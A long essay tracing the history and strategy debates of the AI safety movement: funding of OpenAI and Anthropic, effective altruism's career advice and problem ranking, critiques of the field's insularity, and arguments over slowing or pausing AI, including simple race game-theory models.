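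OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in commitments from donors including Musk, Altman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. Musk had argued that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and had promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't. He gave $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He later sued, accusing Altman of turning OpenAI towards making money without his knowledge. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims for that reason.

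OpenAI was racing DeepMind almost from its first day. On the morning OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone joining, and the founders soon raised salaries by $100,000. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind, whose chief scientist had worried about AI for longer than he had, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

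Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It explained its grant to OpenAI in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). The grant was $30 million over three years and bought no shares. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work.

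The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. It was looking for organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Closer involvement might also make safety research more respectable and improve safety researchers' careers.

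So OpenAI's work on capabilities was a reason to fund it. The foundation planned to judge the grant by whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did, which was a sensible test. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave outsiders less reason to rely on the foundation's reasoning, though they don't refute it.

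### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. In its funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and promised work on making large models more reliable, on tools for understanding them, and on human feedback. Dario Amodei said the goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them in ways that benefit people. The list of the team's earlier work included "Concrete Problems" as well as GPT-3 and research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers make them larger.

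Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a leading donor to effective altruism, led the next round. Anthropic therefore depended on investors worried about AI risk even more than DeepMind had, although others, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also invested.

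### The argument for a careful builder

The founders seldom set out their reasoning in full, but it amounts to this:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not worried people take part.
2. A careful builder is less likely to cause a disaster than a careless one.
3. Safety researchers need to work with the most capable models.
4. A leading company can set norms that its rivals will follow.

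They concluded that worried people should build it.

It is easier to believe that someone will build advanced AI in the next century than in the next decade. A new company may change the date, so the useful evidence is about how long its rivals would have taken without it. Facebook and Google were certainly trying. In February 2016 Brockman noted that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, and that Google was paying a different researcher $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. But long gaps before anyone matched a result from OpenAI or DeepMind would suggest that these companies brought the date forward. Any success in restraining AI by law or treaty would also count against the idea that nobody can stop it.

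A careful AI developer should sometimes give something up, such as by delaying a profitable release or letting a rival go ahead. Evidence of such care would have to cover years of growing competition, because caution is easy when no rival is close behind. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

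Whether safety research needs the strongest models depends on how well results carry over from weaker ones. If a training method makes small models honest and large ones deceptive, researchers have to study large ones. But in 2021 nobody could fully explain even much smaller and older networks, so there was plenty left to study in those. Companies can also give outside researchers access to frontier models when their work requires it.

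Good evidence that leaders set norms would be cases of rivals voluntarily copying a burdensome practice. Hassabis has since tried to set a norm for the whole industry. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his proposal for an American standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but later a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The head of a leading laboratory can clearly get such an idea discussed, but Hassabis wants the testing to become compulsory, which suggests he doesn't expect a good example to be enough.

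Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because founding a careful company leaves the careless ones in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing companies have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful newcomer has a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence first, and would then have a 10% chance of causing one. If the others carry on as before, the overall risk falls to

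⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20% ≈ 17%.

If they respond by hurrying and their own risk rises to 25%, the overall risk returns to 20%. If they hurry any more than that, the newcomer increases the overall risk, however careful it is.

### Did the worried speed up the race?

Critics say this is roughly what happened. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accused people who warn of extinction of doing their best to accelerate the technology. Landau-Taylor (2025) made the case in more detail in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He argues that worried people inspired ambitious people to build superintelligence by telling everyone it was achievable and supremely powerful. He points to Thiel's meeting with Hassabis, the Open Philanthropy grant, and Musk and Sutskever, who signed the 2015 letter and co-founded OpenAI within the year. From 2015, effective altruists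 also invited the leaders of AI labs to speak and recruit at their conferences.

Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he told two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, that publicity could start an arms race. He says both already knew the argument and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would be greater. His account rests on his own memory of private conversations. He also sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he is accusing people worried about AI risk of defeating their own purpose more than of endangering anyone.

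The links he describes are mostly real, though he overstates some of them. He calls Tallinn a critical early investor in DeepMind, but Tallinn has written that his fund missed the first round and ended up with about 1%. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only 3% of what OpenAI's donors had pledged, but it was not far short of what Musk gave. The OpenAI founders' emails are more damaging, because they show that fear of DeepMind drove the company's hiring and urgency. DeepMind had itself found its first big backer at a conference about the Singularity. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic.

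It is much harder to estimate by how many months or years this sped up AI development. Google and Facebook were already bidding for researchers and might have reached the same results a little later. Karnofsky has since accepted that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. He added that speed isn't the only consideration, and that OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would otherwise have been in its place.

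Defenders can also point to the safety research these companies produced. But critics can point to some of the same research, because training models on human preferences also helped the companies sell them and fund the next ones.

Tallinn says critics who ask why he invests in something he fears usually assume, wrongly, that AI would have come much more slowly without him. But he concedes that their criticism is fair under a theory of decision-making in which people choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Any one worried investor can be right that a company would find the money elsewhere, but if they all invest for that reason, together they supply the money.

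## 2011–2022: Effective altruism supplies careers, money and forums

Few worried people could found an AI company or invest in one. Effective altruism offered the others a career. In 2011 William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in Oxford to advise people who wanted to do good through their work. (The name is roughly the number of hours in a working life.)

Todd recounts in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that the founders of 80,000 Hours first recommended global health, because a $3,000 donation could save a child's life while rich countries would spend over $1 million to save one of their own citizens. They then looked for even larger problems that attracted less help. Future generations seemed a good candidate, since there may be a great many of them and they can't vote or buy anything. This led the founders to engineered pandemics and then to AI.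 In 2016, the year a program mastered the board game Go, they decided that AI was the most likely cause of the next change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

### How 80,000 Hours ranked problems

80,000 Hours compared problems with a rule that Open Philanthropy had devised and that staff at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute helped to refine. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines its three parts:

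- Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
- Solvability, often called tractability, is the share of the remaining problem that people would solve by doubling the effort.
- Neglectedness depends on how few people or dollars the problem already has. The fewer there are, the larger the proportional increase from one more.

Multiplying the three gives the good done by one extra person:

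(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person.

In an example with invented numbers, problems A and B are equally bad, but 100 people work on A and 10,000 work on B. Doubling the workforce would solve 10% of B but only 1% of A, so B is also easier. One recruit enlarges A's workforce by 1% and so solves about 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of A. The same recruit would enlarge B's workforce by 0.01% and solve about 0.001% of B. The recruit therefore does ten times as much good by working on A, even though A is harder.

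In practice 80,000 Hours scored problems by adding up points, with two points for every factor of ten. In its 2017 guide to AI careers, Robert Wiblin gave AI 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. He put the risk of a serious catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. He estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on making AI safe, with $9 million to spend that year, and that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%.

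The 15 points for scale correspond to removing a 3% chance of extinction. Doubling a workforce of 100 would remove a hundredth of that chance. One extra person would contribute about a hundredth of this reduction, lowering the chance of extinction by about three in a million. With more than seven billion people alive, that would save over 20,000 lives on average, before counting anyone in the future.

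Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that an earlier round of scoring rated AI more than a thousand times as promising as health in poor countries. 80,000 Hours did not believe the gaps between problems were so large, and told readers to take the totals with "a lot of salt". The solvability score was the weakest part. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours had replaced a qualitative rating with the percentage of a problem that doubling the effort would solve. This made the calculation work, but for AI the percentage was a guess.

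*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the 2022 version of the guide, estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. By the points table, that growth in spending would lower AI's score by a little over one point. But 80,000 Hours had also raised its guess at the risk to about 10%, which would add back one point, so the score would barely change.

Some effective altruists disputed the rule. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the movement's forum, argued that 80,000 Hours gave neglectedness too much weight. People may neglect a problem because they can do nothing about it. 80,000 Hours accepted that neglect counts in a problem's favour only when people have bad reasons for neglecting it.

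### From advice to jobs

80,000 Hours also helped its readers act on the ranking by advising them individually and introducing them to researchers. In a testimonial printed in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, Zac Kenton, a research scientist at DeepMind, says such introductions played a big part in getting him an internship at a Montreal AI institute. 80,000 Hours also helped him win a grant from the movement for safety research. Wiblin's guide describes Niel Bowerman, a physicist who had planned to go into climate policy but instead became assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute. Organisations tend to publish their successes, so these cases illustrate the path but don't indicate how many people took it.

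Readers took 80,000 Hours' wording very seriously. *The career and the community* (2019) warned that the organisation's headline phrases could have a disproportionate effect. People who heard about a "skill gap" might concentrate on acquiring skills and neglect contacts and reputation, which it considered just as useful. Courses and fellowships have since taken over much of the recruitment. In 2025 the organisation narrowed its work to helping the arrival of human-level AI go well.

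### Where protest and lobbying fitted

The rule ranks problems and has no term for the method a person uses. Campaigning to stop AI and doing alignment research both address the risk from AI, so both get its 27 points. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* criticised this and proposed measuring neglectedness by the people and money behind each solution instead. By that measure, a campaign to stop AI would have scored extremely well in 2017, because hardly anyone was running one.

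The preference for research came mainly from judgements that 80,000 Hours made separately. Wiblin wrote that "ultimately the problem will require a technical solution", and that the field had plenty of money and too few researchers. He recommended technical research first, then research on strategy and policy, including jobs in government. He also suggested support jobs, earning money to give away, and advocacy, by which he mostly meant persuading people to work on the problem or fund it. His list of the ten most significant places to work included DeepMind and OpenAI.

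Wiblin thought public advocacy could easily do harm. He worried that sensational claims might make the issue less credible, and that telling governments AI would give them an advantage over their rivals might start an arms race. The fear of an arms race was reasonable, since talk of superintelligence had already made technology founders more ambitious. But it applies much less to a campaign for a law against building AI than to publicity about how powerful AI will be.

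The rule slightly favoured research over protest. 80,000 Hours assumed that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the one before, so the first few people add the most. But the returns to protest often increase with size. A march may achieve nothing with ten people and change a law with a hundred thousand, so the early recruits look useless when assessed one at a time. 80,000 Hours allowed that returns might increase while a field is very small, but treated this as an exception. Its readers could also add up to four points, a factor of a hundred, for personal fit, which favoured research for anyone very good at mathematics.

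Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the preference for alignment work over opposing AI, since 80,000 Hours considered the cost-effectiveness of both political advocacy and original research extremely hard to calculate. In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, it defended both as long shots that have historically done a great deal of good.

80,000 Hours still favours neglected work but has since changed its judgement about advocacy. In 2026, its *AI safety advocacy* called advocacy careers "impactful and often neglected", and its examples included organising protests and boycotts. It cited a survey in which leaders in AI safety named advocacy as the subfield with the fewest resources relative to its importance. Dickens's *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap* reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations and also concluded that policy advocacy and communication were neglected.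 Some of the people who went into alignment research because it was neglected are now moving into politics for the same reason.

### Money from very few donors

Open Philanthropy was slow to take up AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued that engineers could build AI systems as passive tools, which would avoid much of the danger. The Future of Life Institute later helped change his mind, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

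In May 2016 Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would make AI a priority, under the headings importance, neglectedness and tractability. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years. He expected the results to be mostly good, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, but he thought the stakes were so high that even a small chance was enough to justify making AI a priority.

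His main doubt had been about tractability, because he had believed that AI methods would change so much that early safety research would be useless by the time anyone needed it. He changed his mind because there was a chance that transformative AI would come soon, when current methods might still be in use, and because conversations convinced him that there were technical problems worth working on straight away. He did not reconsider public campaigning in the same way. He thought that publicity had already contributed to inaccurate reporting, and that this could lead to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accordingly offered money for technical research and for "strategic and policy work".

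By October 2016 the foundation had given about $7.5 million to the cause, most of it to Russell's centre at Berkeley. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI was worth $10 million a year, more than the $9 million Wiblin estimated the whole world would spend on making AI safe that year. Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale, since Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI.

A second large donor appeared in February 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund. *Future Fund*, an entry on the effective altruists' forum, records that the fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year to projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI. Its small team included MacAskill, so a founder of the main source of career advice also helped give out the money.

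The fund made grants worth about $100 million before FTX collapsed in November. Its whole team resigned, writing that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its promised grants (Fortune, 2022). The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that some recipients had no funding, while others feared that FTX's new managers would force them to return the money they had received.

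It is harder to tell how relying on so few donors affected the choice of work. Someone who wanted to fund a campaign against AI companies in 2017 would have had to ask a foundation that feared early regulation and was putting its own director on OpenAI's board. If it refused, there was no other donor of similar size to try. Researchers were better placed. By Wiblin's account, there was more money than good people to spend it on, and the groups still short of funding were mostly unconventional ones that couldn't win academic grants. Lack of grants may explain why nobody built a large campaigning organisation, but small protests cost very little, so it can't fully explain why so few people protested outside AI companies.

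### Ahmed and colleagues on how the community produces knowledge

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies the system of advice, money and forums. Field-building is work meant to bring more people, money and institutions into AI safety. An epistemic culture is a group's habits and institutions for deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed had earlier presented the research as work in progress at Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy.

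Ahmed and colleagues examined four kinds of activity through which, they argue, the community sustains itself:

- Career advice and web forums bring people in and give them the same things to read.
- Forecasting puts numbers on beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- Research papers turn the worry into technical problems, and circulate on the same forums.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that a funder has chosen.

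These activities reinforce one another. To show how, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers posted by the same community.

Forecasts similarly supported the career advice. Wiblin's guide cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, in which more than half of respondents thought that machines would probably match people in most professions by 2050. Only 29 replied, and those who found the question interesting may have been more likely to answer.

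Their most important claim is that this culture "fuses" moral convictions and claims to knowledge. 80,000 Hours' score for AI is a good example. Its 15 points for scale combine a factual guess about the chance of catastrophe with a moral view about how much future generations count. Someone who sees only the total can't tell how much of it comes from each. 80,000 Hours did state both assumptions, and offered a quiz in which readers could change them and see the ranking change.

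Open Philanthropy devised the rule for ranking problems, Bostrom's institute helped to refine it, and Wiblin consulted Bostrom, Tallinn and the director of MIRI for the guide. A newcomer who heard the same advice from a funder, a research institute and a careers organisation was therefore hearing something close to a single opinion, and a mistake they shared might survive.

The study can't show that the opinion is wrong. People who work on malaria also read the same papers as one another, take money from the same foundations and care about the outcome, and they are right about malaria. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so they had little basis for saying whether AI safety mixes facts and values more than other fields do. Describing four activities also doesn't show how many people would have worried about AI without those activities.

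Some people came to worry about AI risk from outside effective altruism. Hinton and Bengio built their reputations long before the movement existed and did not need its jobs or grants. Todd points out that both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The worry also predates the movement's forums. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on Ahmed's work, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 that "the catastrophe" of machine dominance would come nearer as machines became more capable.

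Ahmed has since gone further in a podcast interview, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. Its notes describe a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency", with much of that urgency rooted in American hostility to China. Fear that China will build advanced AI first has been useful to people who want to build AI quickly, but some of the urgency came from progress in the technology. Todd notes that since 2020 the median forecast for human-level AI on the prediction site Metaculus has fallen from 50 years away to five, as AI systems repeatedly did things earlier than experts had expected.

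### Replies to the charge of insularity

Members of the community accept part of the criticism. The essays against the neglectedness rule appeared on the effective altruists' own forum. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, asked them what big mistakes the community had made. It also told them to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to other people's, which suggests that deference was fairly common.

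Todd replies to outsiders that the method has a good record. 80,000 Hours recommended work on pandemics six years before COVID-19 and on AI well before ChatGPT. These successes suggest that its staff were good at noticing large problems early. They are weaker evidence that it chose the right response to AI, and it has partly changed its mind about that response.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives a more mixed verdict. It argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Academic review is slow and often hostile to strange ideas, and in 2010 it might have ended the study of superintelligence. But it also makes people answer critics who don't share their assumptions.

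*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes restoring some of that discipline through a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Journals, conferences, funders and laboratories would score research against the code. The proposal starts from the difference between showing what a system can do and showing what it will never do. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent for most software, but the remaining 0.1% could include the disaster that a safety researcher is trying to rule out. Four levels of disclosure would let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details while still allowing someone to check their claims.

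Navaie coded ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations properly and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie calculates that, even allowing for the small sample, such checks probably support no more than about 28% of papers in the field. The calculation accounts only for sampling error, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The test is also rather hard to pass, because other teams usually replicate a result after the original paper is published, too late for it to cite them. Looking for these checks a few years after each paper's publication would be fairer.

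Navaie also tried the scoring system on eight papers, and the scorers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). People can apparently apply the code consistently, but nobody has yet shown that following it makes research more reliable.

If journals and funders adopted the code, outsiders would regularly help check alignment research, which would partly answer the criticism that the field is insular. This would do less to test the beliefs that brought people into the field, such as a 10% chance of extinction, because another laboratory can't replicate them. Navaie also expects adoption to be difficult, because a laboratory that follows the code on its own takes on burdens that its rivals avoid.

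## 2022 onwards: The argument over whether to slow AI down

By 2022, someone was writing an essay every few weeks arguing that people should try to slow AI down. Scott Alexander, a blogger many rationalists read, recalled in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* that everyone agreed with these essays but nothing got done.

In August, Alexander tried to explain why in an essay that also went out on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to a single "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would work on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought AI was already like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he called the two biggest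 capabilities companies.

Alexander could see why developing AI and making it safe might seem to go together, as building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing do. But many people in AI safety believed that nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligence, and that the best hope was to delay it until someone did. Working to advance AI looked like the opposite. Alexander suggested that perhaps they should behave more like environmentalists. Without doing anything violent or illegal, they might glare at a friend who took a job advancing AI capabilities, or push for regulation. Even clumsy rules might help, since European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

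He also gave reasons for hesitating, which Grace summarised in her essay that December:

- Safety advocates have the most influence in the United States and over the more careful companies. If they slow these down, someone less careful will build advanced AI first.
- Preventing this would take an agreement among many countries, some of them powerful and hard to talk to.
- Capabilities researchers are friends of the safety community, and their goodwill helps safety teams get a hearing inside the companies.

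Some readers then cited Alexander as an authority against slowing AI. He asked them to stop, writing "I'm not against it" and explaining that he had only wanted to describe the state of the discussion and move it forward.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* gives another reason for the friendship. Both groups hope for a technological utopia and think AGI is the best tool for building it, and they disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align. Oil companies and environmentalists have no such common goal. Some environmentalists want people to use less energy, and others want plenty of it from wind or nuclear power. A few accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner, for example by removing sulphur from coal smoke. AI Impacts compares alignment researchers to this last group, who might well get on with oil executives. It would like more people to pursue long lives or space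 travel directly, without assuming that someone has to build AGI first.

The comparison helps explain how an alignment researcher can join a company that builds frontier AI without feeling like a traitor. It does less to explain why so few alignment researchers wanted a delay, because a person can hope for a utopia and still be willing to wait a century for it, as Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" recommended.

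### The reasons Grace heard

Grace spent months asking people why they didn't try to slow AI down. She used the phrase broadly, to include reducing the overall rate of progress, moving researchers from riskier projects to safer ones, and halting some kinds of work until people could be confident it was safe.

Besides Alexander's reasons, people told her that a delay would gain only a few years before everyone died anyway. They said it was hard enough to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone the public, and that regulators understood too little about advanced AI to write useful rules. Some thought fast progress was safer, because it would be smoother, or because safety research works best just before the dangerous system arrives. Others said that capabilities work was good training for alignment work, or that it let careful people take part in companies' decisions. A few worried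 that a halt might never end.

Grace suspected that people had other motives too. Some may hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to save them from old age. People who are grateful for technology find it painful to side with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines. Working out how to build a mind is a fascinating problem, and it's hard to feel that one shouldn't do it. Campaigning against someone's project means conflict, which most people dislike. The idea of stopping AI also makes some people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they drop it.

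Grace acknowledged that these were guesses based on conversations in one part of the community. They can explain why people looked less carefully at slowing AI down, but it may still be a bad option, so Grace also had to answer the arguments against it.

### Can people hold back a valuable technology?

Grace challenged the common assumption that someone will build any valuable technology, listing several that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on early recombinant DNA experiments. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying humans, despite having no explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Commercial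 pressure can also be surprisingly weak where nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

Grace's list shows that delay is common. It is weaker evidence about technologies that would give their developers a quick and decisive advantage over rivals, as many people expect AI to do. Grace includes nuclear and biological weapons but adds that they may not be very useful. The great powers rushed to build nuclear weapons, and the agreements that kept most other countries from doing the same came later.

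Grace also thought people had too narrow an idea of what slowing AI would involve. People could persuade funders to put their money elsewhere, restrict the supply of computing power, help worried researchers refuse dangerous work together, or change how scientists publish. Around the start of the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilárd and others kept nuclear findings from Germany by having journals record who had made a discovery but delay publishing it. Co-ordination also doesn't always need a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to, and Grace argued that people who understood that an AI would probably kill them would have as little reason to build it.

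That works only if they agree about the danger. Grace was optimistic, because machine-learning researchers in a survey typically gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. Uber drivers and a make-up artist had also readily shared her worry, though such conversations are weak evidence that people would vote or campaign on the issue. She guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this.

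Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, had predicted that campaigning for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that asking AI researchers to be careful isn't a betrayal, because most of them don't want to destroy the world either. If they would retaliate, she argued, people should call that a threat of punishment. She added that even if alignment researchers had to stay on good terms with the companies, somebody else could do the campaigning.

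Grace thought that slowing AI by even a couple of years would be worthwhile. Safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and the public might change its mind as quickly as it did about COVID-19 in February 2020. Yudkowsky, who now wants a global ban, was more pessimistic at the time. In a passage Grace quotes, he wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought restraint by the leaders would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software also stopped everywhere.

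She also wasn't worried about regulators' ignorance, because obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work well. *We can prevent progress conceptual clarity and inspiration* objects that slowing AI helps only if safety research doesn't slow down with it. Lawyers and compliance officers might hold up both, and could hold up safety research more. For example, if a law required a permit for every experiment on a large model, a small academic group studying deception might give up while a rich company hired someone to fill in the forms. So a regulator who wants to give alignment research more time needs to understand at least enough to recognise and exempt it.

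Grace's most persuasive point was that alignment researchers applied a double standard. They treated the difficulty of designing a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one as a reason to work harder, but treated the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason to stop thinking about it. She said that if Yudkowsky had been as easily discouraged about alignment in 2005, there would be no AI safety community.

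*An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* also asks why the two communities haven't made a pause a top priority. It argues that nobody would need to fear superintelligence if everyone stopped building it. Most of the objections, however, are about people who would keep building it.

### When is it rational to race?

Grace used a simple game to examine the fear that someone else would build advanced AI first. Two sides each decide whether to build it, and a side that builds loses 1 unit. If only one side builds, it also takes 10 units from the other. In an ordinary arms race these are the only payoffs, and building is always the better choice. But suppose that if either side or both build, there is a probability *p* that everything is destroyed and each side loses 10 units.

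A side that builds alone loses 1 by building, then loses another 10 with probability *p* and gains 10 otherwise. On average it gets −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, so each gets −1 − 10*p* on average. A side that abstains while the other builds loses 10 whichever outcome the builder gets.

| Your average payoff | The other side builds | The other side abstains |
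|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| You abstain | −10 | 0 |

Grace worked out the case of a 50% risk. Extending the calculation to other risks gives two thresholds, though they are only as meaningful as her payoffs, which she made up:

- Below 45%, building is always better, whatever the other side does.
- Between 45% and 90%, you should do whatever the other side does.
- Above 90%, abstaining is always better.

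If the risk is below 45%, both sides build out of self-interest and end up worse off than if neither had. Both would gain from an agreement not to build, but each would be tempted to cheat, so the agreement would need enforcement. Between 45% and 90%, neither side wants to build if the other abstains, so each needs only to be confident that the other won't build. That confidence may have to be very high. At a 50% risk, building is worthwhile if you think there is more than a 20% chance that the other side will build. At a 75% risk, that chance would have to be more than 80%.

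This game assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as extinction, which few people believe. If extinction is a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 1%. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because not building a machine doesn't protect you from one that someone else is building. So a person who thinks extinction is far worse than defeat should be keen to agree on restraint, but may still want to race if the other side can't be stopped.

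That last conclusion depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. If the second builder makes the first hurry, as OpenAI may have done to DeepMind, staying out can be the better choice. Suppose that extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units, and that one side is certain to build and creates a 10% risk of it. If the other side raises the risk to 11% by joining in, its average loss is 111 units, compared with 109 if it stays out.

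Grace also built a more complicated model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and some of its safety work helps the other. In one example, an unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent puts no effort into safety. If you put all of yours into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work carries over to the opponent. You also trust the opponent less, since even with an aligned AI they have a 5% chance of wasting the opportunity.

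The best choice in the model is to put everything into safety, though many people would race in this situation. Roughly, getting the opponent halfway to full safety removes half of a 14% danger, or 7 percentage points, while the added risk that he will waste an aligned AI is only about 2.5 points. The result would be different if he ignored your research or had much worse intentions. Grace claimed only that it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower, and her models support that.

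The feared opponent is usually China. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Alexander has since argued that the United States could adopt safety rules without losing its lead. He estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, and that safety regulation would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. He argued that controls on chip exports to China would matter far more. This is a good answer to people who oppose even light regulation because of China, but supporters of a pause need a different one, because a pause would slow American AI much more than a 1–2% rise in training costs would.

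### The case against a pause

The most serious objections to a pause come from people who want alignment to succeed, some of whom argued in 2023 that a pause would make success less likely.

Opponents of a pause argued that nobody gets a complicated system right the first time, so engineers make it safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. A pause, they said, would confine alignment researchers to existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 or weaker. They thought researchers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so there was limited progress left to make on it.

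They also thought the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 had been something like a pause, because alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. The researchers worked on theory, argued on LessWrong and ran small experiments, and much of this work turned out to be of little use. MIRI, the leading centre for theoretical work, later said that its efforts had failed. By contrast, opponents of a pause argued, OpenAI and Anthropic had since used training on human feedback to turn hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants.

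The history is suggestive, but it understates what a pause could achieve. Researchers before 2020 were few and had no capable models. During a pause, they would have all the models built so far, which nobody yet fully understands, and could have far more people and computing power. If they ran out of useful work, governments could allow slightly stronger models. Supporters of a pause also point out that little effort has gone into alignment theory, so its past failures don't show that it is hopeless.

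Another objection is that a pause could make later progress more sudden. Even if companies stop training larger models, manufacturers will keep improving chips, because people also want them for games and science. At the 2010s rate, the computing power that a given sum buys would double every two and a half years, growing 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If the pause ended all at once, companies could jump to much more powerful systems, and researchers would lose the chance to practise on systems only slightly stronger than the last.

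By this calculation, chips would become only about 15% better value during a six-month pause, so the leap would be small. But companies also buy more chips every year, and if they kept doing so during a pause, the total available for training could grow several times over in a year or two. A pause that also limited the number of chips, or ended gradually, would reduce the problem, though politicians might find such a pause hard to design and even harder to stick to.

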